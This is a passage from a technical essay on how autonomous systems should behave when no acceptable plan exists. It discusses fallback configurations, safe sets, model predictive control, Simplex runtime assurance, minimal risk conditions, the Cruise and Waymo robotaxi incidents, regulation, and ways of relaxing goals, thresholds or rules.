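| Grid maps, library 2 | 36 | 31 | 35 | 1 | 3 of 4 |
| Grid maps, library 3 | 36 | 30 | 35 | 1 | 3 of 4 |
| Random grid sequence 1 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Random grid sequence 2 | 36 | 33 | 36 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| Pac-Man | 36 | 23 | 23 | 13 | 0 of 13 |

The manager deferred 5 of the 180 grid episodes. A suitable strategy existed for all five, so the manager deferred because the language model failed to write a controller, not because the requirements were too strict.

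The Pac-Man deferrals were all for games of length 25 or 30. Arya and colleagues deliberately set the capture threshold just above the optimum, so the margin at length 50 was only 0.009. Shorter games give the ghosts less time, so the margin is at least as large, but no controller tested was close enough to optimal to pass at length 25 or above. Even at length 20, the language model's rules passed only after an automatic step removed some poor moves, which cut the capture probability from 0.662 to 0.559, just under the threshold of 0.56.

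A short list of general rules is likely to lose a little performance in exchange for working on many different games, and a threshold this close to the optimum does not allow for that loss.

Verifying a stored controller took a median of 2.7 seconds, while generating a new one took 808 seconds, about 300 times as long. Generation was also slower than having PRISM compute a strategy for the single case at hand, at every size the researchers timed, so it saves time only if the system can reuse the controller. On one group of maps, generating a controller saved time overall after about nine maps of 10 × 10 squares or three of 14 × 14. For a robot that is waiting to start and may never see a similar building again, computing a single-use strategy first would be quicker where the tools allow it.

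Deferring is easy here because the manager decides before the episode begins, whereas the vineyard system has to decide while people and robots are at work.

### Settings prepared in advance

Designers can give a moving system a configuration to fall back on whenever no other is acceptable. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated underwater vehicle with such a configuration. The vehicle measures properties of the sea, and it can change its speed and switch its sensors on and off. For every 10 metres it travels, it must take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements, and its sensors must use no more than 120 joules.

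When a sensor's measurement rate changes, the controller uses PRISM to check the available combinations of speed and sensors, of which there are 147 with three sensors. If it does not identify a suitable one within 2 seconds, it sets the speed to zero. The fastest speed considered was 5 metres per second, so the vehicle travels at most about 10 metres without adequate measurements before the controller orders it to stop. It then waits until a sensor recovers or a person sends new instructions.

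The rule covers both a search that rules out every combination and one that runs out of time. The controller should take the same immediate action in both cases but record them differently. If the vehicle had to take more than 50 measurements every 10 metres, PRISM would show that no combination was good enough, and the controller would store that result as evidence. An operator could then see that the requirement was the problem. After a timeout, a suitable combination might still exist.

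The stopping rule does not depend on which sensors fail, so Calinescu and colleagues could check it before the vehicle entered the water. They used the model checker UPPAAL to verify that whenever the analysis exceeds 2 seconds, the controller goes on to plan for zero speed. The vehicle also starts at zero speed with its sensors off, so it is already in the fallback configuration if the first search fails. In simulations with three to six sensors, the controller used a suitable combination whenever one existed and otherwise kept the vehicle stationary until a sensor recovered.

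The researchers applied the same design to a currency-trading system, which chooses among outside services for tasks such as market analysis and placing orders. If it cannot find a combination that is reliable and fast enough within 2 seconds, it skips the order, so it never trades on incorrect or outdated information.

A fallback can also keep the system working while using more resources. *ActivFORMS* (Weyns and Iftikhar, 2019) describes a wireless sensor network that monitors university buildings in Leuven. If no valid setting is available, every sensor transmits at maximum power and sends copies of its messages to all the neighbouring devices that can pass them on. This uses more battery energy but gives each message the best chance of arriving.

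The network's controller estimates how well each setting works by running simulations, a method called statistical model checking. These estimates have a margin of error, so the controller may reject a setting that is good enough. That wastes a tolerable amount of energy. For the underwater vehicle, a wrong rejection could stop the whole survey, so a more exact check is worth the effort.

### Asking a person for help

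A robot helping someone put on a jacket cannot simply freeze when the fabric catches, because the person may be left with an arm trapped in a sleeve. In *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing*, Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues (2025) let such a robot ask the person for help through a chatbot, change its movement to free the fabric, or abort safely.

The design requires the robot to complete the dressing with probability at least 0.9 and abort with probability at most 0.1. To check requirements like these quickly, the researchers used a model checker to derive formulas for the probabilities in advance. During dressing, the robot updates its estimates of how often snags occur and how often each remedy works, then substitutes them into the formulas. It does not rerun the model checker, so it avoids the vineyard system's minutes-long wait.

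A robot that has already aborted too often should still abort when somebody is in pain, but a controller that treated the limit on aborting as a reason to continue could prevent this. Rafiq and colleagues avoid this problem by having the robot reduce its speed and force, or stop moving, if the estimated risk exceeds its limit. If the robot exceeds the limit on aborting, its designers need to improve it, but the decision to stop depends on the person's safety at that moment.

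In the published model, the robot counts its own attempts to free the fabric and aborts when it reaches the maximum, but it does not count its requests for help. If the person's attempt fails, the robot chooses again between asking, trying by itself and aborting. In one of the paper's analyses, it asks with probability 0.65 each time. If the person fails nine times out of ten, about one snag in 22 leads to six or more requests. The process ends eventually, but the person probably won't welcome another request after failing five times.

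The researchers tested the basic reactions to snags and discomfort in physical trials. They analysed the higher-level controller only through formulas, so the paper gives no evidence of how often the controller would request help from real people or how they would respond.

### Making re-planning stop

A loop must end if some whole number decreases on every pass and can't fall below zero. The delivery robot's charge is such a number and limits it to two delivery attempts, but planning uses no charge in the model. If the lift is out of order and a van is on the ramp, the robot could request a route from its planner, receive none and request one again indefinitely, though a real robot would eventually drain its battery.

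Some searches, such as random sampling for a path that does not exist, never finish, so the system needs a time limit. If each search stops after T seconds, control always returns to the rest of the system.

The system also needs a record of which planning methods have failed, so that it doesn't retry them until the model or the requirements change. With K methods and a limit of T seconds per search, it then spends at most K × T seconds planning between changes. If C changes occur during the mission, the total planning time is at most (C + 1) × K × T seconds. A delivery robot with three methods, 30 seconds for each and four changes would spend at most 5 × 3 × 30 = 450 seconds on planning.

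This limit depends on what counts as a change. If any change to the model erased the record of failures, a robot that updates its estimate of the lift's reliability after every attempt would erase the record each time. The underwater vehicle's controller starts a new analysis only if a sensor's rate has changed enough to matter. Significant changes may still keep occurring, so the mission also needs an overall deadline.

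When a method involves chance, the same request can fail once and succeed the next time, so a sensible rule would allow a small, fixed number of repeats before using a different method. On the grid maps, 12 of Arya and colleagues' 17 attempts to write a controller succeeded, so a second attempt after a failure may be worthwhile there. In the Pac-Man tests, all 13 attempts failed. They involved only two game lengths across three sequences of episodes, so at least seven repeated a length that had already failed in the same sequence. At the median time of 808 seconds per attempt, 13 failures would take almost three hours.

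The counters have to cover the whole job. In the dressing robot's model, freeing a snag resets the timer for the dressing movement. A sleeve that kept catching could therefore extend the session well beyond the time the designers intended, even if each attempt stayed within its limit.

Finally, the planner has to report failure explicitly, and the rest of the system must have an action for it. The vineyard algorithm lacks this step. Designers can check for such gaps before deployment. For example, Calinescu and colleagues used UPPAAL to verify that their controller never gets stuck between steps and that its analysis, planning and execution each finish once started.

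The result should also record which plans the search covered. *Software Architecture and Task Plan Co-Adaptation for Mobile Service Robots* (Cámara, Schmerl and Garlan, 2020) describes a planner that saves time by examining only a fixed number of the shortest routes. If none of them works, a longer route still might, so the planner should report that it found no suitable plan among, say, the ten shortest routes. The system can then try the eleventh before it gives up.

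The overall deadline has to leave enough time and energy for the fallback. The delivery robot needs 1 unit of charge to return to its bay, so it must stop planning while it still has that unit. If it uses the last of its charge on another search, it will be stranded in the lobby even if the search finds a route.

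## What should a machine do physically when it has no plan?

Waiting is an action with its own outcomes, and leaving it out of a model amounts to assuming that it does no harm and uses no resources. A delivery robot whose planner has failed still uses power and may be blocking a lift that other people need. Stopping is usually fine in a quiet lobby, but a drone that stops its motors falls, and a car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash behind it.

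In the delivery robot's model, waiting uses no charge. Suppose instead that the robot loses 1 unit of charge for every hour it waits. If it is in the lobby with 1 unit left, it can go home now, but if it waits an hour, it will be stranded there as well as failing to make the delivery.

### Safe sets

A *safe set* is a set of acceptable states in which the system can always remain, because each state has at least one action whose possible outcomes all stay in the set. Control engineers call this a controlled invariant set. It resembles the inductive set that proves a goal unreachable, except that *every* action must stay inside an inductive set, since the proof has to cover all possible plans. A safe set needs only one such action per state because the robot chooses what it does.

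Suppose the delivery robot's owner insists that every run end with the parcel delivered or the robot back in its bay. The safe set then consists of the upper floor, the bay, and the lobby with at least 1 unit of charge. The robot can park permanently on the upper floor or in the bay, and it can return to its bay from the lobby. The set excludes being stuck on the ramp and being in the lobby with no charge.

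A program can compute a safe set by starting with all acceptable states and deleting any state from which no action is guaranteed to keep the system in the remaining set. It repeats this until there are no more states to delete. If the trip home used 2 units, for example, the program would delete the state of being in the lobby with 1 unit left. The robot could then no longer try the lift with 3 units, because a failed attempt would leave it with 1. Starting from 5 units, it could try the lift only once, and its chance of delivering would be 0.9.

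### What a guaranteed way home costs

If the trip home again takes 1 unit, the owner's rule bars the ramp and any lift attempt that could leave the robot with less than 1 unit. When the robot has 5 units, the rule lowers the best achievable probability from 0.995 to 0.99.

| Charge in the lobby | Best probability without the rule | Best probability if the robot must end delivered or home |
|---|---|---|
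| 2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 0.999 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |

Guaranteeing a fallback can therefore make a threshold such as 0.995 infeasible. A sixth unit doesn't help, because a third lift attempt would leave nothing for the trip home. The robot needs 7 units to make three attempts and keep one unit for the trip home.

Over 1,000 deliveries from 5 units, the policy that uses the ramp fails about 5 times and leaves the robot stuck each time. The policy with a guaranteed way home fails about 10 times, and the robot returns with the parcel each time. The guarantee is worth having if a robot stuck on the ramp is more than twice as bad as an undelivered parcel. That seems likely if wheelchair users need the ramp.

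### Keeping the end of the last plan

A robot in motion may lose its plan at any moment, so it needs a fallback that is always up to date. *Model predictive control*, a method that engineers use in chemical plants, drones and cars, can provide one. The controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out only the first step, measures the new state and plans again. To make sure it always has something to do, designers add a condition on how each plan ends:

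1. The controller accepts a plan only if it meets every constraint and its last state is in a safe set.
2. It carries out the first action.
3. It looks for a new plan of the same length that also ends in the safe set.
4. If it finds none in time, it keeps the rest of the old plan and adds one action that stays in the safe set.

The plan in step 4 is as long as the old one and meets the same constraints, so a controller that starts with a valid plan has one at every later step. This property is called *recursive feasibility*. The 2000 survey *Constrained Model Predictive Control*, by Mayne, Rawlings, Rao and Scokaert, sets out the standard way of obtaining it.

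Suppose the delivery robot drives down a corridor at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 2 seconds and 2 metres to stop. Its current plan is to drive on for one second and then brake, stopping after 4 metres. It accepted this plan because its sensors showed 4 clear metres ahead. If the planner crashes half a second later, the robot carries out the rest of the plan, stops within the same 4 metres, and adds a final action, which is to stay stopped.

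Recursive feasibility guarantees that the robot always has a safe plan, but that plan may not reach the goal. The guarantee holds only while the constraints stay the same. Reapplying a reliability threshold at every step breaks it, because a single failed lift attempt can then rule out every plan.

People can also walk into the corridor. Robust versions of the method leave enough room for anything that might happen within stated limits. Someone walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second could cover 4.5 metres during its 3-second plan, so the robot would need 8.5 clear metres. In a shorter corridor it would have to drive more slowly, and in a crowded lobby it might not be able to move.

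### A simple controller in reserve

Many systems have a main controller that is too complex to verify, such as a large neural network. The *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), pairs such a controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. A monitor decides which of them is in charge:

1. The main controller proposes an action.
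2. The monitor works out every state the system could be in by the time of its next check.
3. If the simple controller could still recover from all of those states, the monitor allows the action.
4. Otherwise the simple controller takes over, while recovery is still possible.

In the corridor, the simple controller just brakes. The robot needs 2 metres to stop from full speed. If the monitor checks every half second, the robot may travel another metre before the next check, so the monitor has to intervene when an obstacle is 3 metres away. With a limit of 2 metres, the robot could pass one check slightly more than 2 metres from the obstacle, begin braking only 1 metre from it, and hit it at about 1.4 metres per second.

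Aviation engineers call this approach *runtime assurance*. Some F-16 fighters have a system that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls it upright, climbs, and hands control back to the pilot. Its designers made it act very late because pilots would not accept a system that kept interrupting low flying.

The advantage is that engineers only have to verify the monitor and the simple controller, which fits Littlewood and Rushby's argument for a backup simple enough to contain no faults. But both controllers may rely on the same faulty information. If the delivery robot's gauge shows 3 units when only 2 remain, the monitor will allow a lift attempt that uses up the charge needed for the trip home.

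### The minimal risk condition

For cars, the end of a fallback is usually called the *minimal risk condition*. The term comes from J3016, in which the engineering association SAE International defines levels of driving automation from 0 to 5. The 2021 edition describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over when prompted. At level 4, the system must be able to reach the minimal risk condition by itself. The car can pull over, but J3016 also allows it to stop in its current path.

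A safe set contains only states that someone has judged acceptable, whereas a minimal risk condition only has to lower the risk. A car that stops in the middle of a junction is less likely to hit anything, but it may block an ambulance while it is there.

Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, wants J3016 to set a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he considers a robotaxi that is waiting for remote help. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, it belongs at level 4. If it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, Smith says it arguably belongs at level 3. The classification matters because a level 3 system needs a person on hand, and a robotaxi may be empty.

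### Cruise, October 2023: the wrong fallback

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi braked hard but still hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres (20 feet) before stopping again.

The car had a plan and was not waiting for help. An engineering analysis that Cruise commissioned from the firm Exponent found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling out of traffic is a reasonable way to reach a minimal risk condition after a minor side impact, but it was the worst available choice with a person under the car.

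A safe set must allow for such mistakes. When a system is unsure which state it is in, an action is safe only if it is safe in every state that the system can't rule out. A car that has just hit something and cannot tell where the pedestrian went should stay where it is, because blocking a lane for a few minutes does little harm compared with what moving might do.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and the company soon halted driverless operations across the United States. In November it recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would stay still after a crash of this kind. Cruise had left the dragging out of its first reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business that December.

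### Waymo, December 2025: waiting for help

Staying put worked badly two years later. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo robotaxis stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes across the city.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars have a plan for dark traffic lights, which is to treat each one as a four-way stop, but that they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. But so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some added to the congestion while they waited.

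According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo had 70 remote operators for a national fleet of about 3,000 cars. That may be enough on an ordinary day, when few cars need help at once. During the outage, more than 1,500 cars were out of action for at least two minutes. If they had all asked for help at the same time, and each operator had dealt with one car a minute, the last car would have waited more than 21 minutes. The real requests were spread over many hours, but operators also had to help cars in the rest of the country, and stationary cars blocked others that then needed help too.

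Counts of the stoppages differ slightly. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* cites Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more, though one car may account for several. The county's transport agency counted at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve by hand (SFCTA 2026). At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline.

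Requesting help can be a good fallback for one car but a bad one when a thousand cars do it at once. Like a vote among three programs, it works only if failures are independent, and a power cut affects every car in the area at once. Smith raised two further problems soon after the outage. A poor system for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. And if robotaxis are blocking one another, somebody has to free them in the right order, which is difficult if the software treats each car separately.

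Waiting also needs a time limit. A car that has had no answer after, say, 30 seconds could pull over if there is room, or treat the junction as a four-way stop and cross if its own sensors show that the way is clear. The second option skips a safety check that Waymo had added out of caution, so its safety depends on how well the car judges dark junctions.

Waymo has moved in that direction. It paused its service during the outage and told its cars to pull over and park. Afterwards it updated the whole fleet so that the cars receive information about power cuts and can cross dark junctions more decisively. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives apologised and described better staffing for major incidents and a system for prioritising urgent problems. KQED reports that they would not say how many extra staff the company had hired, or commit to linking the cars' software to the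 city's "avoid the area" notices, as the fire and emergency departments had recommended.

The same behaviour can have other causes. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a video, posted in May 2026, of two Waymos that stood at a traffic light through ten green phases. The driver who filmed it was stuck behind them for 50 minutes and called the police. A video can't show whether a stationary car has no plan, is waiting for an answer or has broken down, and each calls for a different repair. The operator needs a log of the reason, just as a planner needs to record why it stopped.

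### Waymo, July 2026: no charge left

On 4 July 2026, crowds gathered in and around the Presidio, a park at the southern end of the Golden Gate Bridge, to watch fireworks launched from the bridge. Dozens of Waymo robotaxis got stuck in traffic as people tried to leave. Some stood so long that they ran out of power and had to wait for a tow truck, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that people saw Waymos sit still for as long as 20 minutes and that clearing them took several hours.

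At first, these cars were in the same position as every other vehicle, because the bridge was closed, the roads were full and no route led out quickly. Some then used up their charge while waiting, so they could no longer fall back on driving to a depot or a parking space. The delivery robot that waits in the lobby until it can't get home has the same problem.

A fixed reserve would not have solved this. Suppose a waiting car uses 2 kilowatt-hours an hour for its computers and air conditioning, and needs 5 kilowatt-hours to reach its depot. With 9 kilowatt-hours, it can wait two hours and still get back. If the jam lasts four hours, it will have only 1 kilowatt-hour left when the road clears, so it is in a deep dead end from the moment it enters the jam. To be sure of getting back, it would have to enter the area with at least 13 kilowatt-hours or not enter. An operator that knows about a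 fireworks display can make that decision in advance.

Remote help may not have been available either. Many people in the area lost mobile phone service. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies autonomous vehicles, told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without communications can't get help and stays stuck. He also said Waymo has only a few dozen remote assistants, too few to free 100 cars at once. If both the network and the staff are overloaded, the car needs a fallback that doesn't depend on remote help.

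Waymo attributed the disruption to "extreme traffic congestion" and promised to learn from it. It told Gazetteer SF that unplanned road closures had contributed. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to the state's transportation secretary that Waymos had struggled even before the fireworks began and had got stuck in travel lanes, with shuttle buses trapped behind them. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports that Lurie wants companies to prove their cars can handle large crowds before deploying them at major events. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported other big events, including World Cup matches.

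The two Waymo incidents don't show that the cars crash more than people do. KQED cites Waymo's figure of 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in San Francisco. Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, mentions an insurance institute's study that found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes. But crash statistics don't count blocked ambulances, and a car that stops whenever it is unsure may improve its crash record while creating problems for everyone behind it.

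### What the rules require

Requiring a car to clear the lane would have encouraged what the Cruise car did, while requiring it to stop and stay put would have encouraged what the Waymos did. Regulators have mostly avoided this choice by requiring a fallback without specifying where the car should end up.

J3016 is a voluntary set of definitions with no legal force unless a law refers to it. The 2021 edition is also an international document, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which the standards bodies have listed for revision. Smith warned that the new edition may replace "minimal risk condition" with "mitigated risk condition". He regrets the change, which would make the term an even weaker assurance of safety.

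The United Nations rules already use the newer term. In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle standards approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. There are two parallel texts, and neither took effect at once:

- **UN Regulation No. 185** is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth do, the regulation will enter into force, which can't happen before late January 2027.
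- **The Global Technical Regulation** is for a different group of countries, including the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start bringing it into national law, but can decline if it gives its reasons in writing.

The UN texts distinguish features that rely on a person to take over from features that don't. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a company that sells vehicle security software, explains that if the person fails to respond, the car must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, notes that the rules specify when a car must reach this condition, but not how or where. The car should come to a full stop with its parking brake on, in a place such as the nearest parking space, the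 hard shoulder or the lane it is already in.

A robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane could therefore satisfy that requirement. SAE's *ADS* (2026), an April proposal to revise the reporting rules, pointed out that the draft did not require a report when a car reaches the condition in an unsafe place, or define an unsafe place. Another proposal from the same day, SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would clarify that any car leaving the conditions it was designed for must aim to stop somewhere safe and legal, whether or not a person is available to take over.

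The UN rules are deliberately flexible. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), they rely less on fixed tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented case that the car is safe, and monitoring once cars are on the road. Monitoring could catch a pattern of bad stops, but only if someone is required to report them.

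The European Union has a more specific rule in force for cars that park themselves at no more than 30 km/h. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), such a car must go directly to a minimal risk condition if it recognises that it is damaged or that someone is misusing it. It may leave that condition when a driver switches it to manual and drives it away. If it only seems to have left its permitted area because of a brief positioning error, it may carry on. A rule this strict is workable in a car park because a stationary car there blocks little. The regulation also removes the limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year for self-parking cars, though the limit still applies to other driverless vehicles.

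Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is much more general. It requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this, but doesn't require them. Article 14 comes closer to requiring a safe state, because it provides for human overseers to be able to stop a system safely. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Neither article applies directly to cars, which have their own approval law, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

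Tsipursky reports that the US regulator NHTSA warned in July 2026 of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency crews, and said later that month that it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles. Tsipursky wants the standards to cover what a car does when its confidence drops and what a remote operator may authorise. California already regulates one part of the fallback. Since 1 July 2026, it has required operators of driverless cars to staff a phone line on which emergency workers can reach a person within 30 seconds.

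## Which requirement should give way, and who decides?

A robot that has stopped safely still hasn't done its job. If it has no acceptable plan because its requirements are too demanding, one of them has to change before it can continue. For example, the delivery robot can't meet its requirements when it is in the lobby with 5 units of charge and its owner wants a success probability of 0.999. The table gives four ways to make such a problem feasible.

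| What changes | Problem to solve | Result for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Find the most valuable set of goals that some policy achieves with probability at least θ | Nothing left to do, because the parcel is its only goal |
| Reliability threshold | Replace θ with P\*(s₀), the highest feasible value | 0.995 |
| Rules | Violate the most important rule as little as possible, then the next most important, and so on | No help, because no rule stands in its way |
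| Resources | Find the smallest budget for which P\*(s₀) ≥ θ | 6 units in the lobby |

All four assume that the threshold really is infeasible, not that the planner has merely run out of time.

### Dropping goals at sea

*Online Plan Modification in Uncertain Resource-Constrained Environments* (Harris, Hawes and Dearden, 2021) describes an underwater vehicle that can change its goals during a mission. The vehicle spends months at sea collecting datasets, and scientists estimate in advance how valuable each one is. Currents, temperature and marine growth on the hull make its battery use hard to predict, so operators usually hold back a large reserve. As a result, the vehicle could have done more on an average mission.

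Before launch, a conventional planner produces an initial plan and a short plan fragment for each dataset. At chosen points in the mission, the vehicle recalculates the probability that its battery and memory will last. The user sets the minimum acceptable probability, which was 0.841 in the experiments. That is the probability that a normally distributed quantity stays below its mean plus one standard deviation.

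Suppose the vehicle has 85 units of battery left, and the rest of the plan uses 80 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The plan succeeds with probability 0.69, which is too low. Dropping a survey that uses 10 units on average, with a standard deviation of 4, raises the probability to about 0.95.

The vehicle tries removing each goal in turn, along with any actions that serve only that goal. It keeps the resulting plans that meet the minimum and picks the one with the best combination of reward and success probability. If none qualifies, it drops one goal and tries again. If it runs out of goals, it aborts the mission, for example by releasing a weight and floating to the surface. This fallback works only in open water, and Harris and colleagues assume that the vehicle is not under ice. When the battery lasts longer than expected, the vehicle adds goals, provided the longer plan also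 meets the minimum.

They tested the method in simulation on four missions, with 50 runs for each mission and battery level. When the vehicle had barely enough resources for its initial plan, it succeeded in 83.5% of runs with a fixed plan and 96.6% with a plan that could change. In successful runs, the vehicle earned 7.7% less reward on average with the changeable plan than with the fixed one, because it had given up some datasets. With 10% or 20% more resources, the changeable plan let it add goals and earn 7.9% more reward than with the fixed plan.

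Harris and colleagues' method earned 93.2% as much reward per unit of battery as OPTIC, a planner that can choose among optional goals. For a fair comparison, they removed the uncertainty about battery use and stopped their method from dropping goals, so the figure measures only how well it adds goals. In another test, editing the plan to remove a goal produced a valid plan in 46.2% of cases, compared with 85.2% for replanning from scratch. The vehicle may therefore give up datasets that a new plan could have kept.

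Editing takes a more consistent amount of time, though, and people can review the fragments before launch. That matters to operators, since in a survey that Harris and colleagues cite, experts worried most that adaptive planning would make vehicles behave unpredictably.

### Bargaining over time and risk

Schedules often fail because a deadline is slightly too tight. In *Continuously Relaxing Over-Constrained Conditional Temporal Problems through Generalized Conflict Learning and Resolution*, Yu and Williams loosen time limits by the amount needed instead of removing them. The loosened schedule can still fail in operation if the system can't control some durations. *Resolving Uncontrollable Conditional Temporal Problems Using Continuous Relaxations* addresses this problem.

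*Resolving Over-Constrained Probabilistic Temporal Problems through Chance Constraint Relaxation* (Yu, Fang and Williams, 2015) added the option of accepting more risk. A *chance constraint* limits the probability of failure to at most Δ, which is the same as requiring a reliability of at least 1 − Δ. The paper's program helps oceanographers plan expeditions, and its example is a robot that has to observe an undersea eruption.

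It is 8:00, and the volcano should erupt at around 10:00, with a standard deviation of 30 minutes. The robot needs 45 minutes to travel each way and 30 minutes to collect samples after the eruption, and it must arrive before the eruption starts. The scientist wants the mission to finish within 3 hours with at most a 5% risk of failure. The robot can be back by 11:00 only if the volcano erupts by 9:45, so the risk of failure is about 70%.

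The program proposes extending the mission to 4 hours and 10 minutes, but the scientist allows only 4 hours. It then proposes raising the risk limit to 7.3%. Of this, 6.7 percentage points come from the chance of an eruption after 10:45, which is too late for the robot to finish on time, and 0.6 from the chance of one before the robot arrives at 8:45. The scientist refuses. Finally, the scientist accepts the program's suggestion to shorten the return trip by 6 minutes, which leaves time for eruptions up to 10:51 and lowers the risk to 5%.

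The program assigns a penalty to each loosened time limit and to any increase from Δ to Δ′. It minimises the total penalty while ensuring that the robot can carry out the schedule with a risk of at most Δ′. Whenever a candidate schedule fails, the program identifies the constraints that clash, and every later proposal must resolve all the clashes found so far. If the user rejects a proposal, the program adds that refusal as a constraint. If no permitted change works, the program returns no solution.

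To avoid underestimating the total risk, the method adds up the risks from the individual durations. This sum can be too high, so the method may propose a concession that isn't needed. It can also be slow. With a limit of 30 seconds, it solved 1,640 of 2,000 test problems when the uncertain durations had uniform distributions, but only 453 when they had normal distributions, which better describe events such as eruptions.

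### Breaking rules in order of priority

A car stuck behind a broken-down vehicle may have to cross a lane marking to get past. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) observes that guaranteeing every rule under all conditions is generally infeasible, so designers need a formally justifiable way to break some of them. Methods that do this are called *minimum-violation planning*.

They usually express the rules in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, such as "never enter region A" or "visit region B, then return to base". Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues point out in *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) that standard methods either find a strategy that satisfies every rule or report failure. Their algorithm gives each rule a reward and finds the strategy with the highest total reward for the rules it satisfies.

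Adding up rewards can undermine the intended priorities. If the most important rule has a reward of 5 and two lesser rules have 3 each, the algorithm will break the important rule to keep the other two. Rewards of 4, 2 and 1 avoid this, because each is larger than all the lower ones combined.

Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, rank requirements in a strict order. In their example, avoiding a collision comes first, making progress second and staying in the lane third. They sort each violation into one of a small number of levels, where 0 means no violation.

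| What the car does | Collision | Lack of progress | Leaving the lane | Combined number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to its lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Passes, gets farthest and does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in its lane and makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Hits something | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The planner compares the levels of two manoeuvres from left to right and chooses the manoeuvre with the lower level at the first difference. The car therefore passes the broken-down vehicle and returns to its lane. If staying in the lane ranked above making progress, the car would stay behind the obstacle. The planner only applies the order, so the people who set it have decided what the car will do.

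Sorting violations into levels prevents tiny differences from deciding the choice. With exact measurements, a plan that violates the top rule by 3.005 ranks above one that violates it by 3.006, even if it is far worse on every other rule. Levels also let a computer store the whole comparison as one number, which in the table is 32 times the collision level, plus 4 times the progress level, plus the lane level. The lower levels can never add up to enough to outweigh a higher one, so an ordinary optimiser can minimise this number without changing the order.

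When actions have uncertain outcomes, planners can order their aims in a similar way. Lacerda, Parker and Hawes, in *Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications*, plan for a robot that has to visit three rooms in an office building. Each of their doors is open with probability 0.9. The method makes three calculations:

1. Find the highest probability p of completing the whole task.
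2. Among policies that achieve p, find the greatest expected progress r.
3. Among policies that achieve both p and r, find the one with the lowest expected time.

For the three rooms, p is 0.9³ = 0.729. If the robot finds a door closed, it goes to the nearest room it hasn't visited, so it completes as much of the task as it can. It also takes a detour to avoid a 0.2 chance of ending up in a forbidden spot, such as one where it would block a fire exit. The calculation took about 9 minutes, most of it on the second and third steps, so a robot would need to do it in advance.

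Lacerda and colleagues' method doesn't require a threshold. It returns a policy whether p is 0.999 or 0.1, so an owner who needs 0.8 has to compare p with that figure. Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska argue in *Specification Revision for Markov Decision Processes with Optimal Trade-off* that the method's measure of progress suits tasks such as visiting a set of places in any order but can produce undesirable behaviour in others. For example, a robot that has to open a valve and later close it may do more harm by only opening it than by doing nothing.

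### What penalties can hide

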